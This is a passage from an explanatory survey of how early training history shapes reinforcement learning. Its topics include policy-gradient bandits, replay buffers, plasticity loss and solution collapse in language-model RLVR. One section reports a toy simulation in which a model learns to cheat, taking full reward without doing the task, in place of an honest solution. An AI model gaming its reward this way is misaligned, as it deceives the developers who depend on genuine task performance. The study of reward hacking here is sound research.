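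The early history thus has a permanent effect on equally good actions, while its effect on actions with different rewards fades slowly. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) cites earlier proofs that, with exact gradients, the policy's shortfall from the best possible reward shrinks like $1/t$, multiplied by constants that depend on the starting policy and can be very large.

### An honest solution against a cheating one

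In a 2026 post for the research group Geodesic, Edward Young and Lennie Wells simulated a case where the action with the highest average reward is one the developers don't want. A model can attempt a task honestly, which works on 80% of tasks and so gets an average reward of 0.8. It can cheat, which always gets the full reward of 1 without doing the task. A third action fails and gets no reward.

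With the exact gradient, the policy learned to cheat when honesty and cheating started out equally likely. When cheating started out rarer, the policy first learned to be honest, but with longer training it learned to cheat, because an honest policy can still raise its reward by cheating more.

The reciprocals show the timing in an example where honesty starts at a probability of 10%, cheating at 5% and failure at 85%, and the learning rate is 0.1.

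| Updates | Honest | Cheating | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5% | 85% |
| 130 | 64% | 20% | 16% |
| 340 | 48% | 48% | 4% |
| 690 | 8% | 91% | 1% |

At first, the average reward is low and both solutions have a large advantage, so how often the learner tries each one matters most. The honest solution's lead grows from 2:1 to 3.2:1. It is still growing after 130 updates, so an observer who stopped then would see an honest policy. Once the average reward approaches 0.8, the advantage of honesty disappears, while cheating still has an advantage of almost 0.2.

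The honest phase lasts longer when cheating starts out rarer. Once failure has practically disappeared, the probability $p$ of cheating grows at the rate $0.4\,p^2(1-p)^2$. Cheating then takes about 2,700 updates to rise from 1% to one half, and about 25,000 if it starts at 0.1%. Under the natural policy gradient, the growth rate would be $0.2\,p(1-p)$, and the same changes would take only about 230 and 350 updates. The plain gradient is slower because a rare action gets few samples and therefore small updates.

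The variety of training tasks may also matter. *Physics of RL*, a post about another toy model, compares reasoning that explicitly aims at reward with behaviours that earn high reward without such reasoning. In that model, reward-seeking can prevail from a lower starting probability if the training is more diverse. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line when starting probability and training diversity are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

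Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient*, points out a related imbalance between tasks. The gradient gives more weight to tasks that the policy already solves often, so early success on a task leads to more learning on it. Osband's remedy multiplies each sampled update by a factor, called a gate, that is nearly 1 for a rare success, nearly 0 for a rare failure and about one half for familiar actions. For a task with a 99% success rate and one with a 1% rate, this reduces the ratio of their weights from 99:1 to about 50:1 when only successes produce updates. In a test on recognising handwritten digits, where the program learned only whether its guess was right, the gate closed about half the gap to training with the correct labels. The gate helps the policy find rare successes sooner, but it only reweights new samples and does not undo old updates.

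### Luck in the first samples

The exact gradient has no randomness, but real training does. The learner usually samples a group of $G$ attempts from the current policy and compares each reward with the group's average. If $n_i$ of the attempts used action $i$ and $\hat r$ is the group's average reward, the update in Geodesic's simulations is

$$z_i \leftarrow z_i + \eta\,\frac{n_i}{G}\,(r_i - \hat r).$$

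This is the earlier rule with the action's probability replaced by its share of the sample. An action that doesn't appear in the group gets no update, and there is no update at all if every attempt in the group earns the same reward.

In the earlier example, with starting probabilities of 10%, 5% and 85%, a group of eight has a 16% chance of including the second good action but not the first. Only the second action's logit then rises. If that action appears once, the rise is $0.109\eta$, more than twice the expected amount. In a group of 64, the chance of such a sample is only about one in 870.

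Young and Wells started many simulated runs with the two best actions equally likely. The exact gradient would have kept them tied forever, but chance put one action ahead and its lead then reinforced itself. Runs with small groups and a high learning rate ended with very different mixtures of the two actions. The mixtures varied less with larger groups, a lower learning rate and more steps.

Rad and colleagues compare this randomness to genetic drift, in which chance changes the frequency of a gene in a small population. In their approximation, the random part of each update is proportional to $\eta/\sqrt{G}$. A lower learning rate takes more steps to cover the same distance, and the independent errors in those steps partly cancel, so the accumulated randomness is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\eta/G}$. Making the groups four times as large would halve it, as would using a quarter of the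 learning rate for four times as many steps.

In the honest-or-cheating model, chance also changed the outcome from some starting policies. They led to honesty under the exact gradient, but with the same length of training they sometimes led to cheating when the learner happened to sample cheating early.

Two actions can also earn the same reward while differing in ways the reward doesn't measure. Young and Wells give the example of a model that completes a coding task while "feeling happy" or "feeling distressed". They also simulated two motives that produce the same actions in training but different actions elsewhere. The training curves were indistinguishable whichever motive started ahead, but the policy behaved well in new situations only if the good motive had started ahead. They stress that these toy models don't prove that language models behave the same way.

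### Steps that are too large

A high learning rate can also make the policy commit to a poor action. Jordan, Neumann and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The Cliff of Overcommitment with Policy Gradient Step Sizes*, using a small two-dimensional world with two goals. The nearer goal gives a reward of 1, the farther one gives 10, and every step subtracts 0.01 from the reward. They ran a basic policy-gradient method with 800 randomly chosen learning rates between $10^{-8}$ and $10^4$, for up to 100,000 attempts each.

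Learning rates below the best one usually led to a good policy, although very low rates took much longer. Just above the best rate, the chance of success dropped sharply. Jordan and colleagues traced this to the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices across actions. Higher rates made the entropy fall faster, and failed runs got stuck at a steady reward with little entropy left. Successful runs also had temporary drops in reward, but they recovered as long as the policy kept exploring.

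Jordan and colleagues found the same cliff with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, both in the small world and in a simulated four-legged robot. Overcommitment doesn't explain every failure. Some neural-network policies failed even at low learning rates, and the researchers suspect this is related to the networks losing their ability to change.

These results seem to conflict with *Small steps no more* (2025), which proves that the basic sampled method reaches the best action with probability 1 at any constant learning rate. The theorem covers bandits in which no two actions have the same average reward. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends it, under further assumptions, to policies in which each action's logit is a weighted sum of that action's features.

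The proof relies on a property of softmax that slows the learner's commitment to one action. When the learner samples action $a$ and gets reward $R$, it adds $\eta(1-p_a)R$ to that action's logit, without subtracting an average from the reward. These additions shrink as $p_a$ approaches 1, so even if the learner picks the same action every time, the chance of picking another falls no faster than in proportion to $1/t$. As under the Roth–Erev rule, that is slow enough that the learner is certain to try another action eventually.

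"Eventually" can be a very long time. Suppose a learner has two actions, each with a probability of 50%, and the first one it tries always gives a reward of 1. At a learning rate of 10, the first reward cuts the other action's probability to about 1 in 22,000. The learner then needs roughly 1.2 billion more choices to have an even chance of trying the other action once. At a learning rate of 0.1, it would need only one or two more. The bad start fades in theory, but in practice this learner is trapped, as were the failed runs in the experiments.

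The natural policy gradient preserves the ratio between equally good actions on average, but it lacks this brake when it learns from samples. Each further reward adds at least a fixed amount to the favoured action's logit, so the other actions' probabilities shrink exponentially, as they do with a fading sum. The learner may then become truly trapped, choosing one action for ever, even a bad one. *Small steps no more* describes this failure for the natural gradient and another accelerated method.

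### What counts as forgetting

A policy-gradient learner has no list of old rewards to discount. To weaken the influence of its history, one has to weaken the changes that old rewards made to the logits. Weight decay does this most directly by shrinking every logit a little at each step:

$$z_i \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,z_i + \eta\,p_i\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

An update from $k$ steps ago then has a weight of $(1-\eta\lambda)^k$, as in a fading sum with $\varphi = 1 - \eta\lambda$. In the urn models, a neglected action's propensity fades to zero, and so does its probability. But if all the logits fade to zero, the actions become equally likely, so weight decay makes neglected actions more likely again.

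It doesn't always erase a lead. Take two equally good actions that both have a probability close to $p$ and an advantage $A$. If their logits differ by a small amount $\delta$, their probabilities differ by about $p\delta$, so

$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} = (pA - \lambda)\,\delta.$$

The lead shrinks only if $\lambda$ is greater than $pA$. A lead may grow early in training, when advantages are large, and shrink later as they decline.

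With two actions that pay 1 and one that pays nothing, the two good actions end up equally likely from any starting point if $\lambda$ is above about 0.012. At $\lambda = 0.032$, for instance, each gets 47.5% and the bad action keeps 5%. Below the threshold, one of the good actions stays ahead permanently. Erasing the lead in this example therefore lowers the reward somewhat, since the success rate can't go above about 97.6%. The comparison with large networks is only approximate, because weight decay there shrinks the network's weights instead of the logits directly, and each logit depends on many weights.

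An entropy bonus also favours an even spread. It adds $\tau$ times the policy's entropy to the quantity that training maximises, and the best policy then has

$$p_i \propto e^{r_i/\tau}.$$

The starting probabilities don't appear in this formula, so equally good actions end up equally likely for any positive $\tau$. In the three-action example, $\tau = 0.44$ gives the same 47.5%, 47.5% and 5%. A smaller bonus reduces reward less but takes longer to even out a lead. Jordan and colleagues consider entropy bonuses only a partial remedy for overcommitment. The bonuses can prevent a complete collapse, but nobody knows how to set their strength reliably.

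Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which works against forgetting. The usual penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The best policy under this penalty has

$$p_i \propto p_i(0)\,e^{r_i/\beta},$$

where $p_i(0)$ is the starting probability. Two equally good actions keep their original ratio for as long as the penalty applies. With $\beta = 0.214$, the policy that started at 10%, 5% and 85% settles at about 63%, 32% and 5%. The penalty stops the 2:1 lead from growing to 10:1, but it also makes the lead permanent, whereas an entropy bonus would remove it.

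The penalty can also keep a policy mostly honest when cheating earns a higher reward. In the honest-or-cheating model with the same $\beta$, the higher reward multiplies the odds of cheating by only about 2.5. A policy that starts out 100 times as likely to be honest as to cheat therefore stays about 39 times as likely, however long it trains. Likewise, a policy that starts out 100 times as likely to cheat as to be honest would still mostly cheat even if honesty earned the higher reward.

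Rad and colleagues find a similar balance in their model of GRPO. With a penalty for leaving the starting policy, the share of wrong answers settles between zero and its starting value, provided the automatic checker is better than chance. They also analyse a penalty for moving away from the previous step's policy. This penalty limits the size of each step, but its reference point moves with the policy. With small steps it gives the replicator dynamics, so equally good actions keep their ratio on average, but actions with higher rewards still take over. Only the penalty tied to the starting policy lets early history outweigh a difference in reward indefinitely.

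## Deep reinforcement learning from stored experience

The policy-gradient learners in the previous section use each sample for one update, or a few, and then discard it. Many programs that play video games or control simulated robots instead store their experience and train on it repeatedly. After each action, such a program records the situation, the action, the reward and the situation that followed. This record is called a transition, and the collection of transitions is called the replay buffer. Between actions, the program draws a random batch of transitions from the buffer, usually with each equally likely to be chosen, and uses the batch to adjust its neural networks.

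One of these networks, the critic, predicts how much reward will follow an action. Its training target is the reward in the transition plus the discount factor $\gamma$ times the critic's prediction for the next situation. The target for an old transition therefore changes whenever the critic does.

### Why the earliest experience gets the most training

The transition from step $t$ competes with $t-1$ others when it enters the buffer, with $t$ others one step later, and so on. If the program draws $\beta$ transitions per step, then by step $N$ it has drawn that transition about

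$$\beta\left(\frac1t + \frac1{t+1} + \dots + \frac1N\right) \approx \beta \ln\frac{N}{t}$$

times. Kang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control*, prove bounds of this form. In their experiments, $\beta$ is 2,560, because the program makes ten updates per step and each uses 256 transitions. Over a million steps, the formula gives the following counts.

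| Step at which the transition entered the buffer | Expected number of draws |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36,800 |
| 10,000 | 11,800 |
| 100,000 | 5,900 |
| 500,000 | 1,770 |
| 900,000 | 270 |

The first tenth of the experience gets about a third of all draws, and the first half gets 85%. Some programs limit this imbalance by deleting the oldest transitions once the buffer is full.

Replaying a transition doesn't add its reward to a running total, so this differs from cumulative weighting. If an action earned a reward of 1 and nothing followed, each replay moves the critic's prediction towards 1, not up by 1. In a bandit, a table of scores fitted to the whole buffer would contain each option's ordinary average reward. At any moment, old and new transitions in the buffer are equally likely to be drawn, so a learner that could always fit its whole buffer equally well would not favour the old ones. The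 extra draws of old transitions do harm only if early training changes the network in ways that later training can't undo.

### The primacy bias

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) argued in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that deep reinforcement learning agents have "a tendency to overfit initial experiences that damages the rest of the learning process". They called this the primacy bias, a term borrowed from psychology. A network overfits when it matches particular examples so closely that it does worse on others.

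The first experiment, an extreme case, used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a common method for controlling robots, to teach a simulated four-legged robot to run. SAC normally makes one update per step. In the "heavy priming" version, the program collected 100 transitions, made 100,000 updates on them alone, and then continued as usual. After almost a million further transitions, the program still hadn't recovered. Nobody would train a program this way in practice, but SAC also did badly on the same task when it made nine updates per step from the start.

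Nikishin and colleagues then gave a copy of the failing nine-update program new random weights and started its buffer with the transitions the original had collected. The copy learned quickly and came close to the best possible performance. The failing program had therefore collected good enough data, but its network could no longer learn from them. The students in the Technion experiment, by contrast, lacked the evidence to correct a bad first impression. A damaged network can also lead to a lack of evidence, because a program that acts badly tends to collect worse data.

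### Resetting the network and keeping the buffer

Nikishin and colleagues proposed to remedy this by giving the last layers of the network new random weights every so often while keeping the buffer. They tested the method on three programs.

| Program and tasks | Layers reset | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | Last of 5, every 20,000 steps | 0.38 | 0.48 |
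| SAC, robot control from direct measurements | All, every 200,000 steps | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, robot control from images | Last 3 of 7, every 200,000 steps | 569 | 762 |

Each score is an average over the middle half of the results, which limits the effect of a few very good or bad runs. On the Atari scale, 0 is random play and 1 is human performance, while the robot tasks have a maximum score of 1,000. The gains are between 26% and 34%, but on Atari the average score rose in 18 games and fell in 8.

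The benefit depends heavily on the replay ratio, the number of updates per step. For SAC, the scores were as follows.

| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

At one update per step, resets seem to lower the score, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. More updates make SAC steadily worse without resets, but resets let the program make many more updates on the same data, and most of the gain over ordinary SAC comes from this.

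A reset works because it erases what the network learned but keeps the experience stored in the replay buffer. In one task that SAC could already solve, performance dropped after each reset and recovered within a few thousand steps. When Nikishin and colleagues also emptied DrQ's buffer at each reset, it had to learn almost from scratch.

They also checked whether early history persisted elsewhere. Resetting the layers to their original starting weights worked about as well as choosing new ones, so unlucky starting weights weren't the problem. Clearing only the optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes, had almost no effect. The optimiser keeps averages of past gradients, but each gradient's influence on them mostly fades within about 10 to 1,000 updates.

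### Sampling old experience less often

Kang and colleagues argue that resets aren't enough, because the program still draws old transitions far more often than new ones. However, they count draws over the whole of training, and draws made before a complete reset can't directly affect the new weights. Suppose the program resets the whole network at step 800,000 and stops at step 1,000,000. Between those steps, it draws each of the first 800,000 transitions about 570 times and the one from step 900,000 about 270 times. The new network therefore trains on the first transition about twice as often as on the one from step 900,000, whereas over the whole run the program draws the first more than a hundred times as often.

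Their experiments give better support. They trained SAC with ten updates per step and seven resets, and regularly measured the critic's error on every part of the buffer. As training went on, the error on the newest transitions rose despite the resets.

Their remedy is recency weighting applied to the data. A transition that is $k$ steps old gets the sampling weight

$$\max\left(\tau,\ (1-\epsilon)^k\right).$$

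Without the floor $\tau$, old transitions would almost never be drawn, which Kang and colleagues found can harm performance. They used $\epsilon = 0.0001$ and $\tau = 0.1$, so a transition's weight falls for about 23,000 steps and then stays at a tenth of its original value. This is a mild form of forgetting, since in a buffer of a million transitions the newest 23,000 get only about 8% of the draws, compared with 2.3% under equal sampling.

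Kang and colleagues combined this weighting with a critic that grows from three layers to seven after a reset. On two simulated robots, the final scores were 53% and 27% higher than with resets alone, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the weighting from that of the extra layers. Their full method, Forget and Grow, usually did better than three strong competitors across 41 tasks, with three runs per task. However, it also starts from a different base method and uses a larger critic.

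*Fisher-Guided Selective Forgetting* (2025) also argues that the buffer continually reinforces early experience. To counter this, it uses Fisher information, a measure of how strongly a network's predictions depend on its weights, to guide what the network forgets.

### Loss of plasticity

Later researchers have attributed the problem more to the condition of the network than to the early data. In the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024) describe plasticity as a network's ability to adapt quickly to new targets. Researchers can measure how much plasticity a network has lost by training it and a fresh network on the same new task, with the same training budget, and comparing their final errors. Nikishin and colleagues had already made a similar comparison when they gave the failing program's data to a fresh copy.

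A network that has lost plasticity often shows one or more of these signs:

- **Dormant units.** Some units produce almost no output compared with the rest of their layer. A ReLU, a common type of unit, outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If its input is negative for all the data, no gradient reaches its weights, so training can't revive it directly. This is a small case of trapping inside the network.
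- **Growing weights.** As a program gets better, it collects more reward and the critic has to predict larger numbers. Large prediction errors cause large updates, which can make the weights grow quickly and later training unstable.
- **Collapsing feature rank.** Before its final layer, the network describes each situation by a list of numbers called features. When the rank collapses, these lists vary in only a few independent ways. Different situations then look similar to the final layer, which makes it harder to predict different rewards for them.

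These signs often occur together, and researchers don't know which of them cause the others. Klein and colleagues consider changing data the most likely underlying cause. The program reaches new situations as its policy changes, and the critic's targets change because they include its own predictions.

Three findings show that plasticity loss doesn't require the conditions that Nikishin and colleagues emphasised, though overfitting to early data could still be one way to damage a network. Standard Double DQN, a program for Atari games, loses plasticity in some games without a high replay ratio. Klein and colleagues therefore think that a high ratio amplifies the problem rather than causing it. Juliani and Ash found plasticity loss in PPO, which has no long-term replay buffer. Sokar and colleagues found dormant units even when a program trained on a fixed set of data rather than on experience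 it gathered as it learned.

#### Which remedies should work

If the network has overfitted its early data, standard remedies for overfitting should help. Nikishin and colleagues tried two on SAC. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, cut the score from 501 to 219. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights similar to the weight decay in the previous section, cut it to 412. They also tried eleven strengths of L2 on the heavily primed program, and none restored its performance. These results are evidence against ordinary overfitting. They don't fully fit the growing-weights explanation either, since L2 keeps weights small, but Klein and colleagues note that L2 often interferes with learning to predict reward.

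If the problem is the network's condition, it should be fixable without changing the data or erasing what the network has learned. Hussing and colleagues rescaled the critic's features to a fixed length, so that growing weights in the early layers couldn't inflate its predictions. With this change, heavily primed programs could do as well as unprimed ones. The primed programs had still trained heavily on the same kind of tiny early sample, so the sample alone can't explain why other primed programs fail.

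Another method, plasticity injection, adds new layers without changing the network's current predictions. It freezes the old final layers $h_\theta$ and adds two copies of a new set, so that the prediction for situation $s$ becomes

$$Q(s) = h_\theta(s) + h_{\theta_1'}(s) - h_{\theta_2'}(s).$$

The copies start out identical, so their outputs cancel, and the program then trains only $\theta_1'$. Anything the old layers wrongly learned from early data is still there immediately after the injection. If performance then improves a lot, a lack of trainable capacity was probably holding the program back.

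Resets should help under both explanations, so their success isn't evidence for one over the other. They may also help in a third way, by changing which actions the critic overrates, which would make the program explore more. No single sign of plasticity loss accounts for their success. For example, Lee and colleagues reduced the sharpness of the network's error surface, because many researchers associate sharpness with lost plasticity. Programs that were reset still earned more reward, even though their error surfaces were much sharper.

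The two explanations also imply different kinds of path dependence. If a network overfits its first experiences, copies that start with different experiences should end up with different weaknesses. If training on changing targets reduces the network's ability to learn, all copies should learn more slowly later, whatever they saw first. The heavy priming test can't distinguish between these because it only compares primed programs with unprimed ones. A better test would prime several copies equally heavily on different small samples, including some collected by a good policy.

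### When accumulated history helps

People designed the update rules of all the programs above. *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) examined Disco103, a rule that other researchers had found by automated search. Disco103 is a neural network that calculates how the agent's network should change. It carries an internal state from one update to the next, so it has a memory of the training run. The search also determined how this memory weights old events.

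Luo kept the rule's weights fixed and changed only its internal state. In some runs he reset the state to zero after every update, and in others he froze it at a value it had reached earlier. The agent's network kept learning in every case. The main task was Catch, a small game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. Luo multiplied all rewards by a constant and measured the final score, where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect.

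| Rewards multiplied by | State left alone | State zeroed after every update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The memory was essential when rewards were small and made no difference when they were normal or large. Disco103 keeps separate running averages of quantities that depend on reward size. When Luo froze only these averages, the score at 0.001 again fell to almost zero. The memory may therefore help partly by adjusting the updates to the usual size of the rewards.

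On a larger version of Catch with normal rewards, the agent scored 0.97 with the state updated as usual, 0.95 with the state frozen after 400 of 20,000 updates, and 0.79 with the state held at zero. Most of the benefit came from the state built up in the first 2% of the run. In a miniature version of the game Breakout, however, the agent did nearly as well without the state at each of the five reward scales Luo tested.

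Luo tested when history is harmful by copying the state from one run into a new agent and multiplying that agent's rewards by 0.001. He then either let the state change or reset it to the copy after every update.

| Source of the state | State could change | State held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Run with the same reward scale | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Run with rewards a million times larger | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| Random values | 0.68 | 0.44 |

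An agent that started without a transplanted state scored 0.68. History from a suitable run seems to have helped the new agent, while history from an unsuitable run seriously harmed it only if the rule couldn't revise that history. With rewards multiplied by 1,000, every version scored at least 0.99.

These averages come from 12 runs each and are imprecise. The 95% interval for the ordinary agent ran from 0.34 to 0.91, and the same setup had scored 0.83 in the earlier experiment. The evidence also comes mostly from small games. In the full Atari game Pong, the agent didn't learn to play in any of Luo's 30 runs, so he couldn't test the effect of memory there. With a second learned rule, OPEN, keeping the memory gave a clear benefit in only one of six comparisons.

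#### Old data after the task changes

Luo also compared Disco103 with DQN, an older program that learns from a replay buffer. After 87,000 steps of training on Catch, he either reversed the controls or changed where the agent could earn its reward. The table gives the average score over the remaining 87,000 steps.

| Program | Controls reversed | Reward moved |
|---|---|---|
| Disco103 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
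| DQN, buffer of 100,000 transitions | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| DQN, buffer of 28,672 transitions | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| DQN, large buffer emptied at the change | 0.88 | 0.62 |

Disco103 seems to adapt much faster than DQN with the large buffer, but at least half of the data in that buffer came from the old game until about 50,000 steps after the change. The smaller buffer, which matches the amount of experience that Disco103 keeps, had replaced all its old data after about 29,000 steps. With that buffer, DQN did better than Disco103 after the controls reversed and only slightly worse after the reward moved. Freezing Disco103's internal state before the controls reversed changed its average score only from 0.56 to 0.55, so that state had little to do with its recovery.

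Emptying the buffer helped DQN after Luo reversed the controls, because the old transitions then paired each movement with the wrong result. It was very harmful when Nikishin and colleagues tried it with DrQ. DrQ's task stayed the same, so its old transitions were still accurate, and its newly reset layers needed them to recover. When the game didn't change, DQN scored 0.93 with all three buffers, so in Catch it lost almost nothing by discarding accurate data.

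## Language models trained on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses policy-gradient methods, with fresh samples instead of stored experience. A language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain it to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. They can then improve its reasoning with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the reasoning that led to it.

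### One problem with three solutions

A common method for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem, or prompt, it goes through four steps:

1. The model generates a group of $K$ complete attempts, called rollouts.
2. The checker gives each rollout a reward $R_i$ of 1 or 0.
3. The training program computes each rollout's advantage, $A_i = (R_i - \bar R)/\sigma$, where $\bar R$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its rewards.
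4. It adjusts the network's weights to make rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with a limit on the size of the change.

Suppose a model solves a word problem by setting up an equation 30% of the time, by trial and error 8% of the time and by working backwards 2% of the time. It fails on the other 60% of attempts. A typical group of eight might contain three solutions by equation, one by trial and error and four failures. The average reward is 0.5, so every correct rollout has an advantage of 1 and every failure −1. The equation method gets three times as much total credit as trial and error because it came up three times as often. Working backwards gets no credit because it didn't come up. It is missing from about 85% of groups of eight, although it works just as well whenever the model uses it.

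Dividing by $\sigma$ gives more credit to a rare success. A correct rollout has an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only correct one in eight, and 0.38 if seven of the eight are correct.

If each method had its own logit, the exact policy gradient would change the probabilities as follows.

| Success rate | Equation | Trial and error | Working backwards | Effective number of methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
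| 40% | 30% | 8% | 2% | 2.0 |
| 80% | 69% | 9% | 2% | 1.6 |
| 95% | 88% | 6% | 1% | 1.3 |
| 99% | 95% | 3% | 0.6% | 1.2 |

The last column uses a measure from *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), the exponential of the entropy over methods among correct solutions. It equals 3 if three methods are equally common and 1 if the model uses only one. The paper calls a large fall in this number "mode collapse", even though the rarely used methods keep some probability. Moving probability from incorrect to correct solutions doesn't count as collapse, and neither does settling on one wording for each method.

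A real language model has no separate logit for each method, and all its solutions depend on the same weights. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, tested whether one can still treat a method as a single action. They took correct solutions to competition maths problems and calculated how much reinforcing one solution would raise the probability of another. Solutions that used the same method strengthened each other substantially, while those that used different methods had little effect on each other or slightly weakened each other.

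### How far the urn comparison holds

In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) compare GRPO with Pólya's urn and describe their "rich-get-richer dynamics" as identical. In both, a more common option is sampled more often. But the leading colour's share doesn't tend to grow in the urn, whereas under GRPO the more common of two correct methods tends to extend its lead, according to a theorem by Lochab and colleagues.

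Each new ball changes the shares less as the urn fills up, so the shares settle. But GRPO's steps don't shrink with the number of past updates, so chance can keep moving the probabilities as long as some rollouts fail.

Repeated runs from an even start would distinguish the two processes. In an urn that starts with one ball of each of three colours, every final mixture is equally likely, and one colour ends up with more than 95% of the balls in fewer than 1% of runs. Lochab and colleagues used GRPO to train a small softmax policy with three correct outputs. When the outputs started out equally likely, the policy concentrated on one of them, and chance determined which. When they started out unequal, it concentrated on the one that was most likely at the start.

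GRPO resembles the urn in one respect, since its reward doesn't favour one mixture of correct answers over another. If every rollout is correct, the updates stop and the model keeps whatever mixture it has reached.

### Reinforcement learning after a known pretraining mixture

Developers rarely publish all of a model's pretraining data, which makes it hard to trace the source of its later behaviour. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) therefore pretrained their own models for *Echo Chamber*, using maths texts and up to three sets of worked solutions with recognisable formats. TinyGSM's solutions are short Python functions that all have the same name. OpenMathInstruct1 puts code between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary language. The researchers then trained the models with PPO on school-level word problems from GSM8K, rewarding only correct answers, and tracked which format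 the models used.

| Model size (weights) | Solution sets in pretraining | Format that took over |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | All three | TinyGSM |
| 1 billion | All three | Ordinary language |
| 150 million | TinyGSM, four passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM |
| 150 million | TinyGSM, eight passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 |
| 1 billion | TinyGSM, four passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 |

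In the first case, the small model switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format during its first pass over the training problems, which is when its accuracy improved most. The accuracy of its most common answer across 64 attempts rose by about 5 percentage points. But its pass@64, the share of problems for which at least one of 64 attempts is correct, fell slightly towards the end of training.

Models didn't always settle on the format they had used most before reinforcement learning. The model in the third row initially used OpenMathInstruct1's format for 62% of its answers and TinyGSM's for 28%, yet it switched to TinyGSM's. The model in the fourth row started with a similar split but moved toward OpenMathInstruct1's, although its TinyGSM answers were more accurate at the start. It also ended up less accurate than the model in the third row, and Zhao and colleagues call this a failure of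 the training.

The larger model trained on all three sets is harder to explain with a bandit model. At the start, it used ordinary language least often and was more accurate in TinyGSM's format than in ordinary language. If success rates were fixed, the exact policy gradient would not let an action overtake one that was both more common and more successful. But a model's success rate with a format can change during training, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model had more capacity to learn to answer correctly in ordinary language. An early lead therefore matters less when the model can improve at one format faster than at another.

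The choice of quotation marks in one model's code is closer to a choice between equally good actions, because it makes no difference to the answer. The model, pretrained only on TinyGSM, initially used both single and double quotation marks around the description at the top of each function, but settled on one kind during reinforcement learning.

Two changes to the training kept more variety in the model's answers. The first was a penalty ten times as strong for moving away from the pretrained policy. This preserved some answers in ordinary language, with about the same accuracy on a single attempt and a stable pass@64. The second was expert iteration, which trains the model to imitate its own correct solutions, with duplicates removed. Each round restarted from the pretrained weights, so weight changes didn't accumulate. The model shifted only mildly towards one format, but it also learned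 less. With eight passes over TinyGSM in pretraining, PPO reached 60% accuracy, while three rounds of expert iteration stayed below 45%.

### When the loss of methods becomes a collapse

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (G. and Henderson, 2026) later measured variety in the solutions themselves rather than their format. Its test, ModeBench, uses problems with several distinct valid solutions, such as a graph-colouring problem with six correct answers. RLVR concentrated the models' answers on fewer of the correct solutions, even when accuracy held steady or improved. Adding replay increased both accuracy and variety across three model sizes and two training objectives.

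Huang and colleagues argue that when a model loses methods for solving problems, its accuracy eventually collapses too. They trained models from two families, Qwen and Phi, with five versions of GRPO-style training. Accuracy improved for a while and then dropped abruptly in every version, including those that penalized changing the policy too much.

Their explanation combines two theorems. The first is that, when learning rates are small and solutions are long, training probably concentrates almost all the probability for a given problem on one method. The second is that the minimum number of usable methods a model needs across a test set rises with the accuracy it must reach. They conclude that training reduces the number of methods until the model can no longer maintain its accuracy.

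The weak point of the argument is the step from concentration to collapse. A model that always used the same correct method for a given problem would still solve that problem every time, and Lochab and colleagues prove that this policy earns the maximum reward. Losing the alternatives can lower accuracy only if the remaining method sometimes fails, or if training on some problems interferes with others. The second theorem also gives its minimum only up to an unspecified constant. Huang and colleagues prove that the penalties fail when the best method earns sufficiently more reward than the second best, but their proof doesn't cover equally good methods.

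Their experiments suggest that concentration comes before the drop in accuracy. They measured the similarity of updates from different rollouts with a number that is about 1 when the rollouts are nearly independent and rises as they become more alike. This number crossed a warning level of 1.013 before accuracy collapsed.

Huang and colleagues also tried to prevent the collapse. Before training, another language model suggested several methods for each problem, and the model being trained tried each one in a separate group of rollouts. An added term in the training objective kept any one method from improving much faster than the rest. Accuracy was up to 13.4 percentage points higher than with the comparison training methods for Qwen and up to 11.5 points higher for Phi. Part of this gain may come from the suggestions themselves, which can introduce methods the model would rarely have tried.

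### Rewarding correct answers evenly

Lochab and colleagues change the objective so that it favours an even mixture. Let $Z$ be the total probability of a correct answer, $q$ the distribution of the model's correct answers and $u$ the uniform distribution over all correct answers. Their method, UCPO, maximises

$$\log Z - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,q),$$

where $\tau$ sets how strongly uneven mixtures count against the model. For any positive $\tau$, the best policy is always correct and uses every correct answer equally often.

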